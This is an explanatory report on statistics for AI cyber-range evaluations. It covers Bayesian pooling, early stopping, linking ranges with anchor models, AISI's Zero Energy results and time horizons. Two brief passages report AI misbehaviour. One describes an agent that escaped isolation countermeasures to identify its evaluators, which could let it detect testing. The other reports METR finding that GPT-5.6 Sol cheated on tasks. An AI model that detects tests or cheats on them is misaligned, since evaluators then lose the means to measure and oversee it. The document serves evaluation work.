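When each range has only a few runs, evaluators can improve the estimate for one range by using results from the others. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by treating the ranges as related but not identical. It estimates an overall completion rate and the variation between ranges, and pulls each range's estimate towards the overall rate, more strongly for ranges with fewer runs. AISI's HiBayES is a framework for fitting such models to evaluation results.

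As a simplified example, take an overall rate of 50% with a standard deviation between ranges of 20 percentage points. A model completes one of these ranges in 3 of 10 runs. In the notation used above, the weight on that range's own result is

s² / (s² + v/n) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.025) ≈ 0.62

The combined estimate is therefore 0.62 × 30% + 0.38 × 50%, or about 38%. If the model had instead had only two runs on that range and failed both, the weight would be about 0.24 and the estimate would again be about 38%. With so little data, the estimate would come mostly from the other ranges.

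Whether this is an improvement depends on how alike the ranges are. Pulling an agent's result on an industrial range towards its results on corporate networks makes sense if both depend on the same skills, but it could hide a specific weakness on industrial systems. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts next to the combined estimates.

The method also needs an estimate of how much completion rates vary between ranges, and two ranges provide almost no information about this. Even if evaluators knew a model's exact rate on both, a 95% interval for s would extend from less than half the estimate to about 32 times it, assuming the rates are normally distributed. With ten ranges, it would extend from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. With only two, the analyst's prior assumptions mostly determine the amount of pull. A hierarchical model cannot make up for the shortage of ranges,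 but it shows how much the result depends on those assumptions.

### Adaptive stopping with optstop

AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that checks during an evaluation whether more runs are worth their cost. It cancels planned repetitions that aren't, but doesn't interrupt an agent that is still working. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool tracks a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, both for repeated runs of a single task and for all the tasks in a group, such as one model at one token budget. At the group level, optstop uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, partly because stopping some tasks early leaves them with fewer runs than others.

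The optstop tool can end sampling early under two rules. The precision rule applies when the credible interval is narrower than a target the evaluator has set. The stabilisation rule applies when further runs no longer change the interval much, even if it is still wide. If neither rule applies, the evaluation continues to its planned end. Evaluators have to present tasks in random order, because otherwise the early results might come mainly from easy tasks. The tool records each stop and the reason for it.

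Both rules are risky when successes are rare, because a long series of failures can give a narrow, stable interval near zero just before a success that would change the estimate. To guard against this, optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that optstop removed between 57% and 97% of planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. The test used 200 items, each run ten times, for a total of 2,000 runs. It covered nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings, and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. The items came from public benchmarks, including mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and writing tasks.

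Much of that saving is possible because the original plan, ten repetitions of 200 questions, was larger than many purposes require. At a saving of 97%, only 60 of the 2,000 runs remain, so at least 140 of the 200 questions are never run. This is acceptable if the questions are similar enough for a sample to represent the rest. An evaluator with two ranges cannot leave one out on that basis. AISI acknowledges that leaner designs may save less, but argues that removing even a few runs is worthwhile when each is long and expensive.

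The precision rule would rarely apply to a range with ten planned runs, because estimating a completion rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points either way takes roughly 80 runs. An evaluator could set a looser target, but the interval after ten runs is so wide that an estimate from fewer runs would be of little use.

The stabilisation rule could apply, but it might stop testing before a capable model completes the range. A rough calculation can use the exact limits from earlier in place of optstop's intervals. Suppose that a model keeps failing and the evaluator stops once another failure lowers the upper limit by less than five points. This happens after the seventh failure, when the limit drops from about 46% to 41%. The evaluator saves three runs, or up to 300 million tokens. But a model with a true completion rate of 20% fails seven runs in a row 21% of the time and ten in a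 row only 11% of the time, so stopping early would nearly double the chance of recording no completions for such a model.

The safeguard might prevent this, depending on how the tool estimates the success rate. After seven failures the observed rate is zero, which is below the 1% threshold, but a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all rates as equally likely would be about 11%. Evaluators should therefore check how optstop handles short series of failures before using it on a range. AISI recommends first trying the tool on finished evaluations to see whether early stopping would have changed their results. Evaluators can then have it report what it would have stopped while all the planned runs continue, and only after that let it stop runs itself.

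The narrow tasks look like a more promising place to save tokens. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, 350 runs can use up to 875 million. Saving 57% of that would free about 500 million, enough for five full-length runs on The Last Ones. At 50 million tokens per attempt, saving the same percentage would free about 10 billion, enough for 100 such runs. Nobody has shown that optstop saves this much on cyber tasks, but AISI could find out by applying it to results it already has.

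## How a new range is validated against existing ones

Extra runs are wasted if the range itself is faulty, so evaluators check a new range on its own before they compare it with an old one. They start with the checks that take the least effort. If they repair the range after the scored runs have begun, the test changes and they have to repeat those runs. AISI had experts review Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, but they missed a fault that made the range easier.

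### Checks on the range itself

The range first has to work and reset properly. Evaluators start a fresh copy and confirm that every machine and service responds. They then change some passwords, delete some files, and confirm that the next copy shows none of these changes. Ideally, they do this with as many simultaneous copies as the real test will use, and leave some running for as long as the longest expected run. With a 1% chance of a breakdown in each hour, a range would fail in about 14% of 15-hour runs and 35% of 43-hour runs. Those are close to the typical run lengths of two models on Zero Energy, so such a fault would ruin more than twice as many runs for the slower model as for the faster one.

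Evaluators also need to know what an agent can see outside the simulation. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. On a range, an agent could use leaks like this to infer that it is being tested or to learn about earlier runs.

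Next, the evaluators confirm that the objective can be reached. If there is a planted path, someone follows the whole path on a fresh copy of the range, with only the access and tools that the agent will have. A script can repeat this after every change to the range. If there is no planted path, the evaluators must ask experts to study the network and judge how hard it is. The range is solvable if an expert finds a route, but it may still be solvable if none of them do, so the models' failures would remain ambiguous in that case.

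The prompt has to match the network, and a mismatch between them contributed to AISI's July 2026 incident. A script can test whether the machines named in the prompt exist and whether the credentials in it work. Someone who has not seen the design should also read the prompt and explain what the agent must do and must not do.

Evaluators then search for unintended routes. They can check whether any machines can reach each other in ways the design doesn't allow, and have people from outside the design team attack the range. AISI has used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform, and the same method should work on a range. A few unscored pilot runs with the strongest available model may find shortcuts that human reviewers overlooked. A later model may find more, so a range that passes this check may still have shortcuts.

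Finally, skilled people attempt the range from the agent's starting position. If they succeed, they show that it is solvable and provide a human completion time, and they are likely to notice unclear instructions. If two or three people fail, that is only weak evidence that the range is unsolvable. A full attempt at a range like The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, so evaluators may prefer to have people attempt separate sections. The section times are useful, but they exclude the time spent working out which section to attack next.

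### Linking ranges with anchor models

Once the range has passed these checks, evaluators run some models on both the new range and an old one. They use these anchor models to relate the two sets of scores. Each model needs the same scaffold, token budget, tools and internet access on both ranges. Evaluators can reuse old scores only if those conditions have not changed.

The simplest way to link the ranges is to assume that each model has a single ability, a, and each range a single difficulty, d, and that the completion rate p depends only on the difference between them:

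logit(p) = a − d, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the Rasch model, which was first used for educational tests. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. An AI model whose ability equals the range's difficulty has odds of 1, which is a completion rate of 50%. Predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change them.

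Take two models, A and B, that complete the old range in 30% and 60% of runs. On the new range A completes 10%, and B has not been tested. On the old range the difference in ability is

logit(0.6) − logit(0.3) ≈ 0.41 − (−0.85) ≈ 1.25

The formula assumes that this difference is the same on every range. On the new one, B's logit should therefore be

logit(0.1) + 1.25 ≈ −2.20 + 1.25 ≈ −0.94

which corresponds to a completion rate of about 28%. In terms of odds, B's were 3.5 times A's on the old range (3 to 2 against 3 to 7), so they should be 3.5 times A's odds of 1 to 9 on the new one.

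Simpler rules can predict success rates above 100%. On the old range, B's success rate was 30 percentage points higher than A's, or twice as high. On a range that A completes 80% of the time, adding 30 points predicts 110% for B, and doubling predicts 160%. The logit formula predicts 93%.

A's results also give an estimate of how much harder the new range is:

logit(0.3) − logit(0.1) ≈ 1.35

Each of the other anchor models gives a separate estimate of the difference in difficulty. If B completes the new range in 28% of runs, its estimate is also 1.35. If B instead completes 60% of runs on both ranges, its estimate is zero, and no single number describes the difference in difficulty for both models.

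### When the prediction misses

A miss may be noise. If n is the number of runs behind a completion rate p, that rate adds roughly

1 / (np(1 − p))

to the variance of the prediction on the logit scale. With ten runs behind each of the three known rates, the 95% interval for B's completion rate on the new range extends from about 2% to 86%. No result that B could then get in ten runs would clearly contradict the formula. With 100 runs behind each rate, the interval is still about 14% to 48%. More than half of the variance comes from A's result on the new range, because a rate of 10% is close to zero. Anchor models that succeed about half the time give much better links.

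A miss may also occur because the two models were run under different conditions, for instance if the evaluators corrected the prompt between A's and B's runs on the new range. Rerunning both models under the same conditions would remove this kind of miss.

If the miss persists with more runs and equal conditions, the two ranges probably require different skills. B might be better than A at breaking into web services but no better at moving through a Windows network, so its lead would depend on how much of each the range contains. Transcripts can show whether B's failures occur while it is moving through the network, as this explanation implies.

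Irregular has published results that give the formula a rough trial. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber and on CyScenarioBench, a suite that tests whether a model can carry out a full attack workflow and recover from failures on the way. On CyScenarioBench the average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model's odds were about 3.9 times as high. Applying that ratio to FrontierCyber gives these predictions:

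| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, predicted | GPT-6 Astra, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 39% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 41% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 44% | 39% |

The prediction is close for the Hard challenges but 24 percentage points too low for the Easy ones. A difference in skills is a plausible reason, since finding unknown flaws in real products differs from carrying out a long attack. However, the formula describes a single task, and these figures are averages over many. A more able model gains less on a suite that mixes very easy and very hard tasks than on one whose tasks are similar in difficulty. Irregular's difficulty ratings are also rough. The table shows that one link between two suites can be badly wrong for part of a suite, but it isn't enough to identify the cause.

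### Floor effects, saturation and changes of order

The formula fails when a model always succeeds or always fails, because the logit of 0% or 100% is infinite. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that models score at or near zero regardless of differences in ability. Neither of Irregular's two models solved any Elite challenge, so those challenges could not show a difference between them. At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks in Irregular's Atomic suite at least once. By that measure the suite is nearly saturated, because a better model could solve only two more tasks.

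Parts of AISI's narrow suite are saturated. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every current frontier model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of practitioner tasks. Only the expert tasks separated the strongest models, with GPT-5.5 solving 71.4% and GPT-5.4 solving 52.4%.

An anchor that fails every run on the new range barely constrains the link between the two ranges. If A had failed all ten runs there, its true completion rate could still be anything up to about 31%. Even if the rates on the old range were known exactly, the prediction for B would then extend from zero to 61%. Evaluators can add a stronger anchor, record partial progress or allow more tokens. If the anchor instead completes every run, they can use a weaker one or look at results for smaller token budgets.

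A change in the order of models is a more serious problem for the formula than a missed prediction. Under the formula, a model that is better than another on one range is better on every range, however hard. A reversal too large to be chance therefore shows that a single ability score is not enough. Small reversals mean little. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error, so it would not be surprising if a new range put Mythos Preview first.

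### What agreement and disagreement show

Two ranges can agree because they have the same flaw, so a new range may not be valid even if the anchor models perform as the formula predicts. If the scaffold on both ranges hides error messages, models that depend on those messages will do badly on both. Having the same designers can also make ranges agree. SpecterOps, which designed and built AISI's earlier ranges, also helped to build Zero Energy. If its staff tend to choose weaknesses that some models happen to be good at exploiting, those models would do well on every range it builds. There is no evidence that this has happened, but agreement between the ranges could not rule it out. A range by a different builder would be a better check.

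A new range may be built because it is expected to give different results from existing tests. AISI built its ranges because of the gaps that Ghanem described in capture-the-flag tasks. AISI would have learned very little from this expensive work if the ranges had placed every model exactly where the formula predicted from its capture-the-flag scores.

A new range may disagree with an existing one because it tests something different or because it is broken. To help tell which, designers can write down, before any runs, which models they expect to do worse and at which point in the attack. For example, if a new range has more false leads, agents that keep poor track of what they have searched should drop relative to other agents, and their transcripts should show them searching the same places again. If their scores fall because a machine rejects a valid password, the range needs repair.

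### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Infobae reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it, using threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker might proceed) and expert review. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), SpecterOps helped with construction and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes Zero Energy as one of a series of harder ranges that AISI has built since April 2026 in consultation with the NCSC.

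The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts and computers, and a forest is its largest administrative unit, so control of one forest does not automatically give control of another. The defences include automated protection on individual machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators.

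Agents start on a Kali Linux machine that can reach the network but have no credentials for any domain. They must recover the password hash of the built-in administrator account in the research domain. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this one can be reused as a credential. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI gave the agents the objective without hints, and a run succeeded only if the agent supplied the correct hash.

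The designers planted no path to that hash. The NCSC's review found no complete route to it either, according to another outlet's summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

### The results

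Two models released in 2026 succeeded the first time AISI used the range:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no successes | no successes |

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would only lower the success rate to 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its 12 successful runs would have failed under the 50-million-token cap that AISI has used for narrow tasks.

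AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take more than a week one after another, so AISI must have run several copies of the range at once.

Help Net Security, Mathur and Infobae all report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but none gives the number of attempts. This hardly affects the ranking of the models, because even two failures in two runs would differ significantly from 12 successes in 12 runs (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01). It matters a lot for estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, since its true completion rate could be as high as 26% after 12 failures and 71% after three. AISI added that the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

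### The router fault

AISI had intended agents to break into machines on the outer edge of the network before they could reach its protected interior, but a misconfigured router let them skip this step. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, an agent could make its connections appear to come from inside the range. It could then reach internal services and domain controllers (the servers that manage accounts) directly from its starting machine, although it still had no passwords.

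AISI described the actual starting point as one of "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside. The probability of completing the intended attack is

P(complete) = P(get inside) × P(finish once inside)

The Astra runs give evidence only about the second factor, which appears to be high, with a 95% lower limit of 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the model could get past the outer machines only 20% of the time, it would complete the intended range in at most 20% of runs, but those machines might also have been easy for it. The results therefore support the claim that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from an internal position, but they do not show how difficult Zero Energy would have been as designed.

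If the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same advantage, however, its failures are stronger evidence of a limit under those conditions than AISI had planned to collect, because it could not finish even with part of the attack removed. The fault also doesn't undermine the ranking if all three models had that advantage.

AISI wanted to know whether agents could get through a particular set of defences, and the misconfigured router let them go around some of them. Finding the error could still be considered a legitimate success in terms of skill, since real companies have misconfigured routers too and an agent had to disguise its connections to benefit from this one.

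Diario TI reports that AISI's review did not catch the fault. A review of the architecture could not be expected to catch it, because the built network may differ from a sound design. An ordinary connection test might also have missed it, since the internal machines may have been reachable only by disguising the source of a connection. Pilot runs with a strong agent had a better chance of revealing it.

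### Why the results don't put two ranges on one scale

Zero Energy was clearly hard for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the Astra models. To measure how much harder it is than The Last Ones, AISI would need an anchor model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on both ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol can't be that anchor because it is at the floor on Zero Energy.

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol completes The Last Ones 80% of the time and fails all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. Its true success rate on Zero Energy is then probably below 26%, which makes that range at least about 2.4 units harder on the logit scale. The failures put no upper limit on the difference. A second model that completes The Last Ones 99% of the time would be expected to complete Zero Energy in about 90% of runs if it is 2.4 units harder, but in only about 20% if it is 6 units harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are consistent with both.

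The Astra results can't fill this gap, because a model that completes every run, like one that completes none, can't show how much two ranges differ in difficulty. The results also don't show which Astra model is more likely to succeed. GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long as the other Astra model and cost about two and a half times as much, but these figures measure efficiency and can't be directly converted into a difference in difficulty between ranges.

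A smaller token budget might make it possible to link the two ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 73.1 million tokens, so about half of its runs had succeeded by that point. If it sometimes fails to finish The Last Ones within that budget, the two ranges can be linked there. If it always finishes The Last Ones with far fewer tokens, the old range is saturated and the link fails again. AISI could also link the two ranges through another range in its new series, if GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra each complete that range in some runs but not all. This would require two links, and their estimation errors would add up.

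Any such link also requires the same test conditions on both ranges. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so it would have to rerun the anchor models offline on The Last Ones instead of reusing scores from before the July 2026 incident.

The same problem affects another of AISI's findings. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, and that AISI said none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour. Zero Energy may demand skills that the earlier ranges did not, or the models, which were also new, might have done the same on The Last Ones. Running them on that range and reading the transcripts would help to separate the two explanations.

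### The planned redesign

Mathur says the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing results from the two positions would provide the missing factor in the equation above. If an agent completed 90% of runs from inside and 30% from outside, it would have got inside in about a third of its runs from outside. This assumes that an agent that breaks in ends up in as good a position as one placed there, with as many tokens left. In practice it will have used some tokens breaking in, so the estimate would be somewhat low unless the budgets allow for this.

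The two starts may also help with saturation. The Astra models will probably saturate the inside start from the beginning, since it resembles what they have already done. The outside start could bring their completion rates below 100%, where linking works. AISI will still have to treat the corrected network as a new range and rerun the anchor models, because the December scores came from the faulty version. It also plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, and those results will be comparable with OpenAI's only if all the models attempt the same version.

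AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", Engadget reports. According to Infobae, AISI has warned that new ranges could now be overtaken before they are finished. This is a strong reason to run the best available model during construction. A handful of pilot runs, at a few hundred dollars each, costs very little compared with five months of expert work. They could have shown AISI that the range was solvable, that its forecast was wrong and possibly that the router was misconfigured, while there was still time to change the design.

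## What happens when results from different environments are compared

Evaluators have linked few cyber environments with anchor models, so people who compare published scores usually have no common scale. They can still check whether two environments put models in the same order. Kendall's tau measures this by taking the models two at a time. If C pairs have the same order in both environments and D pairs have opposite orders, then

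τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A rank correlation of 1 means that two environments put the models in the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. With few models, the orders can easily match by chance. Two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six, but seven models only one time in 5,040.

### AISI's results from spring 2026

AISI published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on three kinds of test within a few weeks:

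| Test | Model | Result | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert narrow tasks | Mythos Preview | 73% | April |
| | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | April |
| | Mythos Preview | 68.6% | April, with GPT-5.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | April, with GPT-5.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | April, with GPT-5.5 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | April |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | April, then revised |
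| | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | no completions | April |
| | GPT-5.5 | no completions | April |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | May |

Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 have results on both the expert tasks and The Last Ones. GPT-5.4 completed none of its ten runs on the range. In the scores that Digital Watch reported, GPT-5.5 is ahead of Mythos Preview on the tasks and behind it on the range. The two rankings therefore disagree on one of the three pairs of models, and tau is 0.33. If Mythos Preview's task score is instead the 73% that AISI had published earlier that month, Mythos Preview leads on both and tau is 1. With GPT-5.5's revised result, the two models tie on the range. Tau is sensitive to such small changes because it gives a gap of one run the same weight as a gap of ten.

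All four expert-task percentages in the GPT-5.5 report match a whole number of successes in 105 runs, which would fit 21 tasks with five runs each. AISI did average five runs per model on its expert tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. If each model had 105 runs, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 and Mythos Preview in 72. The 73% that AISI reported for Mythos Preview earlier in April would be 77 successes, so AISI's two scores for that model differ by more than the two models' scores in the GPT-5.5 report. The task set, the scoring or the model version may have changed between the reports.

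On the same assumption, GPT-5.5's lead of 19 percentage points over GPT-5.4 is 20 successes, or about 2.9 standard errors if the runs are independent. Runs on the same task tend to have similar results, so the true standard error is somewhat uncertain, but both models presumably attempted the same tasks, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The expert tasks therefore support ranking GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview above GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, but not ranking GPT-5.5 against Mythos Preview.

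The completion counts on The Last Ones are weaker evidence. Three completions in ten runs do not differ significantly from GPT-5.4's none in ten (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.21). Combined, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed 5 of 20 runs, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 completed 0 of 20, which lowers p to about 0.05. That grouping is reasonable, but it was chosen after the results were known. The later version of Mythos Preview is clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 (p ≈ 0.01). Its lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance, whether GPT-5.5 completed two runs (p ≈ 0.17) or three (p ≈ 0.37).

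The later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, so no statistical test is needed to show that it can. The results are weaker evidence that it is better there than GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 also had ten runs, three completions to none again gives p ≈ 0.21.

With small samples, two environments would often produce different rankings even if the true order of the models were the same in both. If one model's true completion rate is 30% and another's is 40%, the better model will tie or trail about 40% of the time when each is run ten times. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, this still happens about 12% of the time. A reversal between two ranges with ten runs per model is therefore weak evidence that the ranges require different skills.

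### Two findings on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Irregular reported that the capabilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the same model had solved a range with stronger security controls in every completed run. A reader of both could conclude that one evaluator was wrong, or that the model had since improved.

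The scores themselves agree on the order of models. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both evaluations. The conflict is between the conclusions that the evaluators drew about hardened targets, and they tested different things:

| | Irregular, FrontierCyber | AISI, Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | one simulated company network |
| Meaning of "hardened" | no definition in the article | a network with strong controls and a reviewed design |
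| Starting position | specific to each challenge | internal access through a router fault, no domain credentials |
| Budget | no figure in the article | median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success |
| Scaffold | no description in the article | no description in Help Net Security's account |
| Success rule | a verifiable outcome for each challenge | one administrator's password hash |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 challenges | 11 of 11 completed runs |
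| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 226 challenges | no successful runs |

Irregular counted successful challenges, while AISI counted successful runs against a single network. Suppose GPT-6 Astra could always break into 38% of targets, its share on FrontierCyber, and never into the rest. If Zero Energy was one of the 38%, the model would succeed in 11 of 11 runs there. AISI's result is evidence that the model succeeds reliably on one target, while Irregular's is evidence of how many targets it can defeat. Both results could be accurate even if the evaluators meant the same thing by "hardened".

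"Hardened" probably means different things for Zero Energy and FrontierCyber. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network that the institute threat-modelled and put through a security design review. Hardening there concerns how the whole network separates accounts, protects administrators and secures its traffic. The targets in FrontierCyber are individual products, such as a browser or a phone, for which hardening would more naturally mean the product's own protections. An agent can take over a well-designed network through the way its services trust one another, without defeating the strongest protections of any single product.

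Zero Energy also lacked some protections that a strict definition of hardening might require. Help Net Security reports that AISI had turned off virtualization-based security, a set of Windows features that keep sensitive data apart from the rest of the operating system, because it didn't work well on the virtual machines that hosted the range. These features included Credential Guard, which protects stored credentials. The software also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, whereas Irregular describes its targets as current. Zero Energy could therefore be hardened without meeting Irregular's definition of fully hardened.

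These differences are documented, but none has been shown to explain the results. Turning off Credential Guard may have helped an agent whose objective was a password hash, or it may have made no difference to the route the agents used. A missing patch matters only if an agent exploited the flaw it would have fixed. Irregular may have allowed far less time or fewer tokens than AISI, but this is a guess without knowing Irregular's budget.

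Irregular's phrase might refer to the Elite challenges, none of which either model solved, but this is also a guess because the article doesn't make the connection. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports seven Elite challenges. A model with a 30% chance of solving each would fail all seven about 8% of the time, so even if the phrase does refer to them, the evidence for a firm limit is modest.

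OpenAI also uses the word "hardened". Socket explains that a model can reach the Critical level of OpenAI's risk framework by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level objective. OpenAI placed Astra at that level, although Irregular, which did its tests with OpenAI, saw no success against fully hardened targets. *Path to Astra* describes separate, expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and operating system. An expert directing the work can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, so the model could succeed in such an assessment but fail in an autonomous run.

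A network can be hardened without anyone actively defending it. Zero Energy, for example, had automated endpoint protection but no one to respond to alerts. Anyone who claims that a model defeated a "hardened" network should therefore list the controls that were active.

The most useful follow-up would be to run GPT-6 Astra on a corrected Zero Energy with virtualization-based security on and current patches installed. If it still succeeded, the missing protections would no longer plausibly explain the difference. Irregular could help with almost no effort by naming the targets, or at least the protections, it had in mind.

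### Skills that improve at different rates

Irregular's short tasks show where a single overall score can hide a difference in skills. Its Atomic suite has three categories:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network Attack Simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability Research and Exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra had the most room to improve in evasion (avoiding detection), but its score there hardly changed. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios, the newer model's odds of success were about 3.9 times the older model's. If one ability determined all of these results, the same increase in odds would have raised the evasion score from 51% to about 80%.

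Some of the evasion tasks may be too hard for both models. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the suite's 22 tasks at least once and had a 100% success rate in the other two categories, so both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. They count as zero in the evasion average, so GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the remaining evasion tasks is well above 52%. The category is also small, and Irregular doesn't report how many tasks it contains or how many runs were made. The flat score is a reason to test evasion separately, but it isn't enough to show that the skill has stopped improving.

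The category scores are at least consistent with the result on Zero Energy. A model that had become much better at attacking networks, but no better at avoiding detection, would gain most on a range where nobody responds to alerts and could gain much less on one with an active security team. Models might therefore rank differently on the two ranges, and both rankings could be correct.

The rule for counting success can also change how large the improvement looks. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so the same runs can be reported as 59% or 90%. Comparing the 90% with another evaluator's average would overstate the model's advantage.

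### Time horizons as a common scale

A time horizon uses human working time to put tasks from different suites on one scale. Evaluators fit a logistic curve, which makes the chance of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. If t is the time a skilled human needs and t₅₀ is the model's time horizon at 50% success, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(t₅₀/t)))

For a task of length t₅₀, the logarithm is log₂(1) = 0, so the success rate is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the logit of the success rate by b, so a large b means success falls steeply beyond a certain length.

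This is the Rasch model from the previous section, except that the evaluator sets each task's difficulty to b × log₂(t) instead of estimating it from the models' results. The evaluator can then compare two suites without anchor models, provided that their human times are comparable and that human time predicts difficulty for AI equally well in both.

To find the time horizon at 80% success, set P to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so

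b × log₂(t₅₀/t₈₀) = ln 4

and therefore

t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−ln 4 / b)

The slope makes a large difference. These three invented models show how:

| Model | t₅₀ | b | t₈₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | 0.5 | about 1.5 hours |
| B | 10 hours | 1 | about 3.8 hours |
| C | 6 hours | 2 | about 3.7 hours |

A and B have the same 50% time horizon, but B's 80% time horizon is more than twice as long as A's. C's time horizon is shorter than A's at 50% but much longer at 80%. A reader with a developer's 50% figure for one model and an institute's 80% figure for another cannot tell which model is ahead without the slopes of their success curves.

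The tasks and the scoring have to match too. METR uses software tasks, while AISI uses its narrow cyber suite. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, and believes the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators with different prompts could therefore get different time horizons for the same model on the same tasks.

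### The trend in cyber time horizons

A doubling time expresses how fast the time horizon is growing. If it rises from h₁ to h₂ over m months, the doubling time is

m / log₂(h₂/h₁)

In practice, evaluators fit a line through results from many models rather than just two. AISI first reported that performance in some areas, including cyber time horizons, was doubling every eight months. It later revised the cyber estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to 8 hours at the first rate and about 34 hours at the second.

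Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI concluded that the doubling rate had become faster over time. Two models above the trend line can reflect either a steeper trend or a single jump, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Results from later models can show which happened, but only if the suite still has tasks that those models sometimes fail.

The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human about 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate at the larger token budget relies on extrapolating the curve beyond the tasks in the suite.

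The scarcity of long tasks also makes the estimate unstable. Suppose a model solves five of the six tasks of eight hours or more, a success rate of 83%. Solving one fewer would lower the rate to 67%. With b = 0.6, that drop corresponds to a time horizon almost three times shorter. Including the shorter tasks in the fit would dampen the effect, but as models become able to solve nearly all of them, these tasks provide less information about where success begins to fall.

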